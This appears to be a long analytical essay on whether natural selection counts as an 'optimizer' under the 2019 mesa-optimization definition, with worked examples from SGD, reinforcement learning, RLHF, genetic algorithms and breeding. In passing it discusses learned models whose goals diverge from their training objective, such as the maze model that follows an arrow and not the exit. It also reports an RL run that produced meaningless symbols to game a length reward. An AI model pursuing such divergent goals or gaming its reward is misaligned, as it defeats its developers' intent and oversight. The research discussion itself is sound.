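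Requiring cumulative selection excludes sieves and rivers that grade pebbles, but it does not exclude everything nonliving. Dennett describes how a blacksmith strengthens steel by repeatedly heating it and letting it cool. Each heating breaks up some of the crystals, and the pieces settle into a new arrangement around those that stayed solid. At the right temperatures, the arrangements tend to improve, and each one starts from the last. Programmers have copied the method in a technique called simulated annealing. Their programs usually calculate a score for each arrangement, which the steel does not do. If building on earlier results is enough for search, the steel arguably searches too. That is much easier to accept than the conclusion that a river searches, since heating and cooling the steel finds arrangements that would be very hard to reach by chance.

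None of this makes the criterion explicit. Suppose the ten stones are lumps of clay. Someone finds the heaviest with the balance, makes ten slightly different copies of it, and repeats the process with the copies. Over many rounds the lumps will get heavier, with each round building on the one before. This is cumulative selection by physical trial, but as with the stones, nobody has recorded what any lump weighs.

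Conversely, the program that goes once through a table of ten weights represents its objective but accumulates nothing, and it still searches under the 2019 definition. Search therefore does not require cumulative selection, though cumulative selection is good evidence of search. Because natural selection is cumulative, it has a strong claim to meet the search requirement, but it still does not meet the explicitness requirement.

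## The case that the definition is at fault

Natural selection probably searches, but it does not explicitly represent what it is searching for. This disqualifies it as an optimizer only if there is a good reason to require the representation. The commenter who debated Fowler in the replies to *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* saw no good reason, and described two machines that train the same language model. The first runs a Python program with an explicit objective, which is roughly to assign real text the highest possible probability. The second is very fast hardware that makes exactly the same changes to the model's parameters but never calculates or stores the objective. If both start from the same model, they will pass through the same series of models, yet only the first is an optimizer under the 2019 definition.

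The commenter thought that nobody had any reason to care about this difference, and knew of no argument about evolution and AI risk that depended on it. All analogies are between things that differ, the commenter said, and evolution, for instance, helped to produce the commenter's toenails, while machine learning did not. Fowler agreed that many differences are irrelevant, but he wanted to know whether the 2019 definition picks out a real kind of thing. Unlike the toenails, a process that everyone calls an optimizer but that fails the definition is relevant to that question.

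The two machines differ in how easily an engineer could change what they train for, much as AlphaZero and evolution do. That matters to anyone who wants to control a training run, but it doesn't affect what either machine does when left alone.

### A line of code that skips its objective

Fowler first guessed that hardware of this kind would be wildly inefficient, like a program that replaces a search with a gigantic table of answers worked out in advance. The commenter answered with one short line of Python:

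`y *= 1.5 - x * y * y / 2`

The line multiplies y by 1.5 − xy²/2. From a reasonable starting guess, a program that keeps repeating it will bring y closer and closer to 1/√x. If x is 4, the right answer is 0.5. Starting from 0.4, the first step gives

0.4 × (1.5 − 4 × 0.4² / 2) = 0.4 × 1.18 = 0.472

The second step gives about 0.498, and the third about 0.49998.

The line is an application of Newton's method, a standard way to find where a function f(y) equals zero. The method replaces a guess y with y − f(y)/f′(y), where f′(y) is the slope of the function at y. To find 1/√x, one can use f(y) = 1/y² − x, whose slope is −2/y³. The new guess is then

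y + (y³/2)(1/y² − x) = y(1.5 − xy²/2)

Repeating the line therefore minimizes the gap |x − 1/y²|. But the program never calculates this gap, because whoever did the algebra derived the update directly from the objective. The code is also very efficient, so an optimizer without a represented objective doesn't have to be slow or bloated. The commenter vaguely remembered a similar case in reinforcement learning (training by reward), where a formula for updating a model came from an objective that the running program never had to calculate.

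However, several objectives fit the same line of code. According to Calculus Subwiki's *Newton's method for root-finding for a function of one variable*, multiplying f by a constant does not change the sequence of guesses. The line therefore minimizes ten times the gap just as well as it minimizes the gap. This is harmless, because both put all possible guesses in the same order. But the line is also exactly one step of gradient descent, with a step size of 1, on the function xy⁴/8 − y²/4. Among positive values of y, that function is lowest at 1/√x too, yet it does not rank the other guesses in the same way. Here are the scores when x is 4, with lower scores being better:

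| Objective | y = 0.4 | y = 0.5 | y = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between 4 and 1/y² | 2.25 | 0 | 1.22 |
| y⁴/2 − y²/4 | −0.0272 | −0.0313 | −0.0252 |
| Distance from the right answer | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

0.6 is a better guess than 0.4 if judged by the gap, a worse one if judged by the function for gradient descent, and an equally good one if judged by plain distance. The code doesn't score the guesses along the way, so someone who reads it can work out where it is heading but can't find a score for each guess.

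### Reading the objective from the mechanism

The commenter also guessed that Hubinger and colleagues required an explicit objective because everything maximizes something if people can invent objectives afterwards. For any trained model, or even a rock, one can make up a rule that gives that exact object a score of 1 and everything else a score of 0. The object is then the best possible by that rule. Requiring the objective to be stored in the system excludes objectives invented this way.

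A weaker requirement might rule them out as well. The commenter proposed that the objective should be fairly easy to deduce from the mechanism of the process, without first simulating all of it. The rock's objective fails this test, because nobody could write it down without already knowing which rock they would end up with. The inverse-square-root line passes, at least if we only want to know which value of y is best.

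Natural selection also seems to pass. Anyone who knows that offspring resemble their parents, and that some variants leave more descendants than others, can tell without watching a wood for a hundred years that the process favours leaving descendants. They can't tell which genomes will leave the most, since that also depends on the wood.

This probably isn't a reason to fail natural selection, since engineers can't read the best parameters for a neural network from its loss function either. They have to train the network. However, an engineer can find the loss of one network by running it on data, without training it. To find the fitness of one genome, someone has to let moths with that genome live and breed, which is already part of natural selection. A stricter test could require that people can score each candidate without running any of the process. But that would also exclude an engineer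 who compares wing shapes by building them and testing them in a wind tunnel, and that engineer is plainly optimizing.

The looser test handles natural selection and the two machines better than the original definition does, but sieves and balls on slopes also pass it. A sieve's criterion is easy to read from the size of its holes, and a physicist can tell without simulating a ball's path that it will tend to lose height on a slope. If sieves and balls are not optimizers, only the search requirement can exclude them.

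The looser test may also do worse on trained networks, for which Hubinger and colleagues devised their definition. Whether an objective is "fairly easy to deduce" depends on who is deducing it. A network might have an objective spread over millions of parameters in a form that nobody can yet make sense of. By the looser test, it would not be an optimizer now but could become one after researchers invented better tools for inspecting it, even though the network had not changed.

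### Selection and control

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski thinks that the word "optimizer" covers two very different things. In *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019), a response to the paper by Hubinger and colleagues, he calls them selection and control. His standard example of selection is simulated annealing on a computer. The program constructs a candidate, finds out how good it is, and tries again, and after many rounds it outputs a single choice. Demski lists four features of such a process:

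- It can construct any candidate in the space directly.
- It gets direct feedback on how good each candidate is.
- How good a candidate is does not depend on earlier choices.
- Only the final output matters.

His example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which has sensors and some means of steering, and flies only one path. Each adjustment affects both where the missile ends up and which adjustments are possible later. To say that it hit a small target, an observer has to imagine where else it could have gone. With selection, the observer can instead compare the output with a random candidate from a known space.

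Demski points out that the 2019 definition covers selection and leaves out control. He does not say this is a mistake, but he doubts that it is obviously right, because some of the systems left out are much more capable than a bottle cap. The table compares five of his examples with natural selection on the two main requirements.

| System | Represents its target explicitly | Searches |
|---|---|---|
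| Bottle cap | No | No |
| Thermostat | Usually | No |
| Plant | Apparently not | No |
| Guided missile | Yes | Probably not |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes |
| Natural selection | No | Yes |

Only the chess program meets both requirements. A guided missile can track its target in a simple model of the world and work out how to reach it by formula, without comparing alternatives. It represents an objective but does not search, the reverse of natural selection. Demski thinks systems start to resemble agents somewhere before the chess program in this list. A trained network that worked like a missile or a plant might pursue the wrong thing very effectively, although it would not explicitly plan to betray anyone.

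Demski puts natural selection on the selection side. In his account, the simplest kind of selection is a filter that accepts some things and rejects others, and natural selection is much more powerful because it repeats the filtering. Putting it there is more natural than excluding it from the optimizers. But Demski also writes that in a selection process the space of possibilities and the utility function (his term for the objective) are "explicitly given". Nobody gives natural selection either of these, so his description of selection has much the same problem as the 2019 definition.

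### One mark out of four

Demski tried several ways to sharpen the distinction, and the best he found was the difference between offline and online algorithms. With an offline algorithm, people care only about the end result, so they can run gradient descent for millions of steps while the network is still useless. Every output of an online algorithm counts, so an engineer would not want to train a new network from scratch on a live website, where each bad answer goes to a real user.

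He decided that this was not quite right either, and natural selection was his counterexample. He considers it "obviously a selection process", but it looks much more like an online algorithm than an offline one.

One reader asked why this was obvious and checked natural selection against the four features. The reader thought it had only one of them, direct feedback on each candidate. Natural selection cannot construct an arbitrary genome, because it only modifies genomes that already exist. Earlier choices affect how good a candidate is, because living things make up much of one another's environment. And the current generation seems to matter at least as much as any final one, though the reader marked this last answer with a question mark.

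Demski had already answered the point about small modifications. A local search checks only candidates close to the last one, but in his view the others are still available. That works for a computer program, which an engineer can restart from anywhere, but it is less convincing for moths, because a population can reach a distant genome only through a chain of ancestors that all survived and bred.

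The requirement that only the final output matters is strange to apply to natural selection, because it describes what people want from a process more than how the process works. An engineer throws away the early versions of a network because nobody needs them. But nobody set out to produce moths, so there is no final moth that the earlier ones were leading up to.

A more important difference is that in control, earlier choices affect how well later ones turn out. Natural selection has this feature in some cases but not in others. Soot hides a dark moth whatever the other moths look like. But if the birds learn to look for the most common colour, a colour will lose some of its advantage as it spreads.

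By the end of his post, Demski suspected that selection and control were more two ways of analysing a system than two kinds of system. A chess program is a controller when it plays a real game, where it can't take moves back, and a selector when it searches thousands of possible moves before making one. Natural selection can also be analysed both ways. Life on earth has had only one history, and each generation limited what the next could be, which sounds like control. Within a single generation, though, many moths are tested side by side in the same wood, which sounds like selection. If Demski is right, we can use the checklist to judge when each analysis of natural selection is useful, but a low score doesn't show that natural selection belongs in some other category.

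### A co-author's defence of search

Mikulik, Hubinger's co-author, gave his own reason for the focus on search in a comment on *Selection vs Control*. He expected systems that search to behave more coherently in unfamiliar situations. Given a very different input, such a system will still choose an output that scores well on its objective, while a controller seems more likely to stop working. He had fairly low confidence in this argument and thought a system might well behave coherently in a wide range of situations without searching. He would have preferred a purely behavioural definition, since behaviour is what causes the harm, but he and his co-authors had not been able to find one.

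He also had a more practical reason. Any agent trained by reinforcement learning does the job of a controller, because it acts step by step in an environment. If every controller counted as an optimizer, researchers would have trouble talking about agents that are *not* optimizers.

Demski agreed, again with low confidence, that a controller without an internal search was more likely to behave incoherently on new inputs. But he thought some controllers could be both simple and coherent, such as a rocket controller with a model of the world and an objective defined in terms of that model. Methods for preventing mesa-optimizers might miss such a system because it would use little computing power for search. Mikulik doubted that the design would work for harder tasks, such as a rocket that has to pick its own target and dodge countermeasures. But he noted that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, two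 programs that play complex video games, did well without any search built into their design, although he could not rule out that they had learned to search internally.

Mikulik's reason for caring about search applies quite well to natural selection. When factories blackened the woods, selection still favoured the moths that left more descendants, which were now the dark ones. The process worked on a new input even though nothing represented fitness. (It doesn't always work. If no moth had carried an allele for dark wings, the population might have died out.) His argument therefore gives a reason to require search, but no direct reason to require an explicit objective.

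There may be an indirect reason to require an explicit objective. A system that searches inside a brain or a computer usually has to judge options it has not tried, and it needs a stored rule or model to do this. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) is mostly about searches of this kind, where there is good reason to expect an explicit objective. Natural selection tries its options out in the world and needs no rule for predicting how they will do. On this view, it is reasonable to look for an explicit objective in a mesa-optimizer but not to require one of every base optimizer.

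Mikulik later became less attached to the definition. In comments collected on the Alignment Forum page *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*, he wrote that he was happy to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimizers. He wanted to keep the claim that an agent's own goals, however one describes them, generally differ from the reward used in training. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, told him that readers of the 2019 paper tended to worry specifically about agents with an explicit search, world model and utility function. Shah wanted them to worry about any agent that generalizes badly in a way that makes it sensible to call it goal-directed, and Mikulik basically agreed. Hubinger, however, told Mikulik that he definitely meant *mesa-optimizer* to refer to something that carries out a search. He thought humans probably count, but as fairly atypical examples.

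### "Optimizer" as a way of looking at a process

In the same comments, Mikulik wrote that describing almost any system as an agent with an objective is a "leaky abstraction", a simplified picture that breaks down in places. He wanted a definition that kept the leaks as small as possible. A more radical response is that people call a process an optimizer when doing so helps them predict what it will do, and that the word never names a kind of mechanism.

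Yudkowsky takes roughly this view in the wiki entry *Optimization*, which he last edited in May 2026. He calls optimization "a viewpoint we take on a process". The viewpoint is useful when people can easily predict something about the outcome by supposing that the process forces it towards a target. Someone who plays chess against Magnus Carlsen or the program Stockfish can't predict their opponent's next move but can predict who will win. To predict where a ball rolling down a complicated mountain will stop, one has to follow the slope from place to place. Supposing that the bottom is its target would give the wrong answer, because the ball gets stuck in a pit on the way down.

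Natural selection still counts as an optimizer from this viewpoint, since it explains how something as improbable as a human body could exist. The viewpoint also supports predictions. A doctor who prescribes the same antibiotic for years can expect resistant bacteria without knowing which mutation will protect them. Neither the explanation nor the prediction depends on where, or whether, the objective is stored. In the same entry, however, Yudkowsky describes an optimization process as a search for actions and plans that are *predicted* to hit improbable targets. Natural selection does not plan or predict, so it fits his first description much better than his second.

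The entry includes a way to measure optimization in bits. An observer ranks the possible outcomes, calculates the probability of an outcome at least this good occurring by chance, and takes the base-two logarithm of one over that probability. A one-in-a-million outcome scores log₂(1,000,000), or about 19.9 bits. Finding the best of 2²⁰ possible designs scores 20 bits whether it takes a million random attempts or 59 small improvements. The process being measured doesn't have to represent an objective, but only because the observer supplies the ranking.

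Dennett had proposed something similar long before, with three "stances" for predicting a system. One can apply the laws of physics (the physical stance), assume that the system will do what it is designed to do (the design stance), or treat it as having beliefs and desires (the intentional stance). Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, disputes Dennett's claim that people can fully understand natural selection only from the intentional stance, as the work of "Mother Nature". He agrees that the physical stance hides the real patterns in evolution. But he thinks that Mother Nature's beliefs explain nothing, because she simply does what she "desires", and that natural selection has a design only in the minimal sense that it fulfils its function. He proposes a simpler stance for selection processes.

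Von Bülow's objection seems right, and it shows what natural selection lacks, which is beliefs. A chess player can lose a winning position by overlooking a threat, so to understand the player's moves, an observer needs to know what the player believes as well as what the player wants. With natural selection, the colour of the bark itself affects which moths get eaten, so an observer doesn't need to ask what selection believes about it.

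Treating "optimizer" as a viewpoint works well for natural selection and for programs whose objectives nobody can find in the code. It also allows for degrees, which helps if there is no sharp line between a system that plans and one that follows rules of thumb. But it is least useful for the problem that led to the 2019 definition. As long as the green arrow is at the exit, an observer can predict both of Hubinger's maze models equally well by assuming that their objective is to reach the exit. The observer can't tell from this that one model will follow the arrow when a new maze puts it somewhere else, but inspecting that model's internal structure might reveal it.

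### Selective and predictive processes

Douglas, a researcher at ACS who works on agency and optimization, would classify processes by whether they use prediction. In *Optimisation* (2026), he gives two possible explanations for why something is very good at achieving an outcome. Predictions about how to achieve the outcome may guide its behaviour, as when a hacker finds a way into a secure system or people genetically modify crops. Alternatively, some process may have selected the behaviour for achieving the outcome, as when bacteria develop resistance to an antibiotic or flowers evolve together with their pollinators. Douglas accepts that many cases are mixed, such as people breeding dogs.

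Douglas thinks people make three mistakes when they treat a selective process as a predictive one. They expect its products to keep achieving the outcome in new conditions, though those products often generalize poorly. They assume somebody intended the results. And when they see little computation, they underestimate how much searching has already happened. Douglas applies this last point to traditions that nobody can explain. He suggests that before abolishing one, people should roughly estimate how much selection went into it.

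This division suits natural selection well because it depends on whether anything predicts fitness, not on whether anything represents it. Nothing in natural selection predicts fitness. One commenter noted that the main idea of the 2019 paper is easy to restate in these terms, as a selective process finding a predictive one with a different objective. A missile with a model of its target would count as predictive even if it never compares alternatives, which resolves one of Demski's complaints.

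Douglas's account handles the bottle cap less well. A footnote adds that either a thing or its maker can make the predictions that guide its behaviour. By that standard a bottle cap belongs in the same category as its designer, although Hubinger and colleagues introduced their definition partly to distinguish the two. The selective category has a similar problem, because Douglas includes both bacteria, which are products of selection, and gradient descent, which is a process that selects.

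His most disputed example is gradient descent, which he classes as selective when it trains a network to play Atari games. One reader objected that the other selective processes start with a varied population and remove some of its members, while gradient descent has no pool of candidates and nothing for them to compete over. Another replied that gradient descent can be seen as choosing among all the possible small steps from its current position, which compete on how much they are likely to lower the loss. This is a very loose use of "competition". In natural selection, dark moths have to exist before birds can overlook them, but gradient descent calculates one direction from the slope without trying the others.

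## Where the criterion sits in gradient descent, breeding and digital evolution

Programmers write a loss function in code for gradient descent, but nobody wrote one for the natural selection of moths. This difference separates the two processes less clearly than it seems to, because the update in a training step makes surprisingly little use of the loss score.

### One training step by hand

In each step of SGD, the program draws a few examples from its data and runs the network on them. It applies the loss function to the predictions, then works backward through the network to find how steeply the loss changes with each parameter. These slopes make up the gradient. It then moves every parameter a little way down its slope.

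Take a model with a single parameter w, which predicts a number by multiplying its input x by w. Suppose that w is 1 and the program draws an example with input 2 and target 6. The model predicts 2, which is 4 too low. If the loss is the squared error, it equals (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of (wx − 6)² with respect to w is 2x(wx − 6), which here is

2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16

The slope is negative, so raising w lowers the loss. With a learning rate (the number that sets the size of the steps) of 0.05, the new value of w is

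1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8

The model now predicts 3.6, and its loss on this example has fallen to 5.76.

The update required the input, the error of −4 and a formula for the slope, but not the loss value of 16. The slope has the same size by coincidence. If a programmer added 1,000 to the loss function, w would still move to 1.8. Training programs usually compute the loss anyway so that engineers can watch it fall, but the stored value has no effect on the step.

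This weakens one way of telling a training program from a wood, which is that the program computes a score for each candidate. A better reason to say that SGD represents its objective is that programmers write the loss as a line of code and the software works out the gradient from that line. If they change the target from 6 to −6, the same procedure moves w down instead of up.

The program has no rival candidates to compare, and it doesn't check whether the new value of w is better than the old one. With a learning rate of 0.3, w would have jumped from 1 to 5.8 and the loss would have risen from 16 to 31.36, but the program would still have kept the new value.

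SGD also doesn't compute the loss over all its data. Suppose the data contain one other example, with input 1 and target 1. When w is 1.8, the losses on the two examples are 5.76 and 0.64, an average of 3.2. If the program draws the second example next, the slope is 2 × 1 × (1.8 − 1) = 1.6, and w falls to 1.72. The loss on that example drops to about 0.52, but the average over both rises to about 3.54. Over many steps, w will hover around 2.6, where the average is lowest, although no step calculates the average.

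SGD therefore counts as a search only if "search" covers moving in a calculated direction, and not just trying candidates against each other, as natural selection does.

### Where training goes when the loss is level

The written loss does not fully determine where SGD ends up either. In the one-parameter example, a ball rolling smoothly down the slope for the equivalent of one step would reach 1.66. The program jumps farther, to 1.8, because the slope gets gentler along the way and the program calculates it only at the start.

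Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, ask which loss function a smooth path would have to follow in order to land where the jumps land. To a first approximation, it is the written loss plus an extra term:

F(θ) = L(θ) + (η/4) × E[ ‖gradient on a random batch‖² ]

L is the written loss, θ the parameters, η the learning rate and E the average over batches. In the example, the extra term changes the loss from 4(w − 3)² to 4.8(w − 3)², and a smooth path down the new curve reaches 1.76, much closer to 1.8. The lowest point is still at w = 3, so here the term changes only the path to it.

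In a large network, many settings of the parameters can share the lowest loss, and then the extra term can affect which one training reaches. *Learning the identity* (Arditi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied this in very simple networks. The smallest multiplies its input by one number, a, and then by another, b, and has to learn to return the input unchanged from examples with random noise in the targets. All pairs with ab = 1, such as 2 and ½ or 1 and 1, have the same loss. A smooth path down the written loss would stop at the first such pair it reached. SGD quickly reached one and then kept drifting until it settled near a = b = 1 or a = b = −1, depending on where it had started.

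The extra term explains the drift. For pairs with ab = 1, the average squared gradient is 4(a² + b²), which is 17 for the pair 2 and ½ and 8 for the pair 1 and 1. With a learning rate of 0.01 and one example per batch, the extra term is about 0.04 for the first pair and 0.02 for the second, while the written loss is 1 for both. A difference this small can matter only where the written loss is level, and there it determines the outcome.

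Seemingly minor details, such as how the weights are written, can also change the result. When Arditi and colleagues wrote each weight matrix in a larger network as the product of two matrices, the network could still compute exactly the same functions, but SGD now drove the weights to zero. Ziyin and colleagues found a sign of the extra term in an ordinary image classifier. When they cut the learning rate partway through training, the gradients grew, as expected if a high learning rate had been keeping them small.

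*Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) points out that this preference among equally good settings disappears if the program uses all its data at every step, because the gradient is then zero at every one of them. But even without random batches, training departs from the smooth path. A learning rate of 0.3 was too high for the example because the curvature of the loss there is 8, and steps grow out of control once the curvature exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate, here about 6.7. According to *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024), when real networks reach this limit, the parameters start to swing from side to side and the loss goes up, but the swings push the network toward places where the loss curves less, and then shrink. The loss rises and falls from step to step but declines in the long run.

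Averaged over the swings, the path looks like smooth descent that is kept out of regions where the loss curves too sharply for the learning rate. Cohen and colleagues derived this description informally and found that it accurately predicts the training of several kinds of network in conditions where the squared-gradient term fails. In *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, Berthier (2026) obtained it as a limiting case for losses shaped like a steep-sided valley with a gently sloping floor, though he describes his results as conjectures with strong supporting evidence.

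Nobody wrote the fence or the extra term into the training program, and the program doesn't compute either of them. So part of SGD's criterion, like the criterion of natural selection, follows from how the process works, and researchers have to deduce it. But this is usually the smaller part. A network trained to classify images learns to do so because of the loss function, and the learning rate mostly affects which of many good classifiers it becomes.

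### Reward that arrives from outside

In reinforcement learning, the program often has no formula for the score at all. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a family of algorithms called REINFORCE. The network chooses its outputs partly at random and sends them to its environment, which returns a single number, the reward r. Each parameter w then changes by

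Δw = α(r − b)e

where α is the learning rate, b is a baseline such as the average of recent rewards, and e measures how much a small increase in w would have raised the probability of the output just chosen (strictly, the logarithm of that probability). If the reward beats the baseline, the update makes that output more likely.

Suppose a unit with a weight w of 0 receives an input of 1 and outputs 1 or 0, each with probability 0.5. It outputs 1 and receives a reward of 1. For this input, w changes by the product of the learning rate, the reward, and the output minus the probability of a 1. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no baseline, w rises by 0.1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05, which raises the probability of a 1 to about 0.512. The program has no record of the reward for a 0 and can't compute it, because the rule that assigns rewards is outside the program.

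Williams proved that, on average, these updates point in a direction that raises the expected reward, even though the algorithm never calculates the expected reward or its gradient. He describes the expected reward as "unknown to the learning system" and says the system's objective is to find the weights that maximize it. Hubinger and colleagues similarly write that in reinforcement learning the base objective is generally the expected return, which is the total reward a policy collects on average. A learner of this kind contains only individual rewards, one after another. Natural selection also works from samples, since the number of offspring a moth leaves is one draw from a range of possible results.

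The comparison is limited because REINFORCE receives a numerical reward and uses it. In a computer game, this reward usually comes from a few lines of code that add points to a score. The system has an explicitly represented objective if the game counts as part of it, but not if only the learner counts, even though the learner works the same way in both cases.

When people give the rewards, there may be no such code to include. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes COACH, a method in which a person watches the program act and gives feedback. This feedback replaces the program's own estimate of how much better an action was than its usual behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) explains that the feedback depends on what the program can already do, so it does not behave like an ordinary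 reward. For example, a trainer may praise a robot's first clumsy step and ignore the same step a week later. The criterion is then outside the program and changes during training.

The code editor Cursor uses a similar arrangement to improve Tab, a model that suggests what a programmer might do next. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, report that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor trains it by reinforcement learning on data about which suggestions people accept and reject. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a small version for another editor. A suggestion counts as accepted if the user presses the Tab key, and as rejected if ten seconds pass or the user edits something else. The program contains a rule for turning keystrokes into rewards but no rule for what makes a suggestion good, which the user decides.

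Most training on human judgments now brings the criterion back into the computer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, called direct human feedback "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Instead, they showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score that would predict the answers:

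P(first clip preferred) = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. If they are 2 and 1, the model predicts that people will prefer the first clip about 73 per cent of the time. The main network then trained on the predicted rewards, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual setup for language models, in which the model writes completions, a reward model scores them, and the training algorithm takes gradient steps based on the scores.

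The reward model is a stored scoring rule, so an engineer can copy it, replace it or reverse its scores. With live raters, the engineer can still reverse the ratings as they come in but can't edit the raters' preferences. The gradient step can be the same in both cases, so the definition classifies these systems by where the reward comes from, not by how the learner uses it.

### A coded score for evolution

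Genetic algorithms use mutation and selection, as natural evolution does, but their selection criterion is written in code. De Jong's *Genetic Algorithms Are NOT Function Optimizers* describes the standard version. The program creates a random population of strings, computes and stores a fitness score for each, and chooses parents with probability proportional to their scores. It then mutates and recombines the parents' strings to produce the next generation.

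This procedure fits the 2019 definition better than SGD does, since it has an explicit objective and applies it to one rival candidate after another. Still, as his title suggests, De Jong thinks it doesn't optimize functions in the usual sense. His example is a population of binary strings that stand for numbers from 0 to 4, with the square of the number as the score. The best possible string is fourteen ones. After five generations, nearly every string starts with a one. But in the populations he prints, the best string is present at generation 200 and missing at generation 500.

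De Jong says that genetic algorithms lack a "killer instinct", and two features of the procedure explain this. Each generation replaces the last, so a string survives only through its offspring, which mutation and recombination may spoil. And when parents are chosen in proportion to their scores, small advantages near the top barely affect the choice. A string that scores 100 is only 0.012 per cent more likely to become a parent than one that scores 99.988.

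He prefers a description from John Holland, who developed genetic algorithms. Holland saw them as a way to divide a limited number of trials between options that already look good and options that might turn out better, so that the total payoff across trials is high. On that view, it makes sense not to spend much effort looking for a well-hidden peak. But the program computes each string's score and never the total, so it does well on a quantity it doesn't represent.

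Programmers turn a genetic algorithm into a good optimizer by adding features, such as always keeping the best string found so far or choosing parents by rank instead of by score. Natural selection has no such additions. De Jong therefore thinks most people would agree that evolution's role is to explore and adapt to conditions that keep changing, rather than to optimize a function. His argument shows that representing an objective is different from reliably maximizing it. The 2019 definition requires a search and a represented objective, but not reliable maximization.

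### Thirty copies of a language model

Evolution strategies, a related family of methods, also use a coded score, but they blend the candidates instead of choosing between them. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used one to train language models with billions of parameters. In each round, the program makes 30 copies of the model and adds different random noise to the parameters of each. Every copy answers the same questions, and a reward function scores the answers. The program rescales the scores so that their average is 0, multiplies each copy's noise by its rescaled score, and adds a fraction of the average result to the original model's parameters. This moves the parameters toward noise that scored above average and away from noise that scored below average.

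In the one-parameter model, the program starts again with w = 1 and makes two copies, with w = 1.1 and w = 0.9. Their losses on the example with target 6 are 14.44 and 17.64. If the reward is minus the loss, the rescaled scores are +1 and −1, and w moves up. Unlike in SGD, the program needs the losses and never calculates a slope. The new w lies a little above the old one, at a distance that depends on the learning rate, so the program keeps neither copy.

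One test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target number. A small model with three billion parameters solved 10 per cent of the puzzles before training, 60.5 per cent after training with the evolution strategy, and at most 32.5 per cent after training with standard reinforcement learning methods. Qiu and colleagues gave every method the same number of practice attempts and tuned only the reinforcement learning methods separately for each model, so the comparison, if anything, favoured reinforcement learning.

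In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for giving answers close in length to the shortest correct one, without checking whether the answers were right. Reinforcement learning sometimes produced strings of meaningless symbols of the right length, unless the researchers added a strong enough penalty for differing from the original model. The evolution strategy didn't do this, even without a penalty. They suggest that because the evolution strategy works with the average score of many slightly different models, it doesn't favor a trick that works only for one exact setting of the parameters, though they say they still lack direct evidence for this mechanism. If they are right, the two methods had different criteria even though their written objective was the same.

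### Breeders with and without a plan

In breeding, the criterion is in the breeder's mind rather than in code. Charles Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* (1859) with a chapter on domestic animals and plants, in which he distinguished two ways that people change a breed. In *methodical* selection, the breeder has a definite result in view. Darwin cites the pigeon breeder Sir John Sebright, who said that he could produce any given feather in three years but needed six for a head and beak. In Saxony, where selecting merino sheep was a trade, experts put the sheep on a table to study them, then marked and graded them. They did this three times, some months apart, before choosing which to breed from.

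Saxon sheep breeding meets every requirement of the definition if the breeders count as part of the system. They compare many candidates by a standard they could describe in advance, and they record the results. Although the sheep do the reproducing, the breeders evaluate them and could start breeding for something else at any time.

In *unconscious* selection, the breeder has no such plan. Darwin's example is a man who keeps pointers, a breed of gun dog. He tries to get good dogs and then breeds from his best, without wishing or expecting to alter the breed. Over centuries, people who behave like this can change a breed a great deal. Darwin also mentions two flocks of Leicester sheep, descended from the same stock, that Mr Buckley and Mr Burgess had each kept pure for more than fifty years. By then the sheep looked like two different varieties, although neither man had set out to make a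 new one. The programmers who accept or ignore Tab's suggestions are much like the pointers' owner, because they want to finish some code and may never think about the next version of the model.

Unconscious selection has an explicitly represented objective for individual dogs. The owner has an idea of a good pointer and compares his dogs by it, though he may misjudge one of them. No one has an idea of what the breed should become, but the definition requires only an objective that scores candidates, and the candidates here are individual dogs. Unconscious selection therefore meets the definition, which shows that a process can do so even if nobody intends its results.

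It also comes close to natural selection. Darwin points out that in a famine, even people who never think about inheritance will save their most useful animals, which will then leave more young than the others. A bird that eats the first moth it sees is a similar case. The owner and the bird both choose for their own purposes, and both affect the next generation without meaning to. However, the owner's ranking of his animals largely determines which of them breed, whereas the bird's choice is one influence among many. The less the outcome depends on any one chooser's standard, the less plausible it is to call that standard the objective of the process.

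### Programs that copy themselves

Computers can also run evolution without anyone choosing which programs reproduce. Grimmer (2026) writes in *Direct From Darwin* that two platforms, Tierra and Avida, carry out real evolutionary processes in a computer instead of approximating them with equations. The biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra around 1990. He started it with one 80-instruction program that could only copy itself into free memory. Copying sometimes introduces errors. The programs take turns on the processor, and when memory fills up, a routine called the reaper deletes some of them, mostly the oldest, though programs that make mistakes move up its queue. Before long, Ray found 45-instruction programs that had lost their copying code and used their neighbours' instead.

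Tierra shows that moving evolution into a computer does not by itself make its criterion explicit. Unlike a wood, Tierra has a clear boundary, and every rule of its world is a line of code that Ray could read and change. Yet no line scores the programs on how well they copy themselves. The reaper's queue does rank them, but by age and mistakes, so it is more like a hazard in their environment than an evaluation of their copying. A program spreads if it makes enough copies before the reaper deletes it. Ray could change which programs did well by altering how much processor time large programs received, just as clean bark changes which moths do well. Fowler's objection about the missing system therefore does not apply to Tierra, but the one about the missing representation still does.

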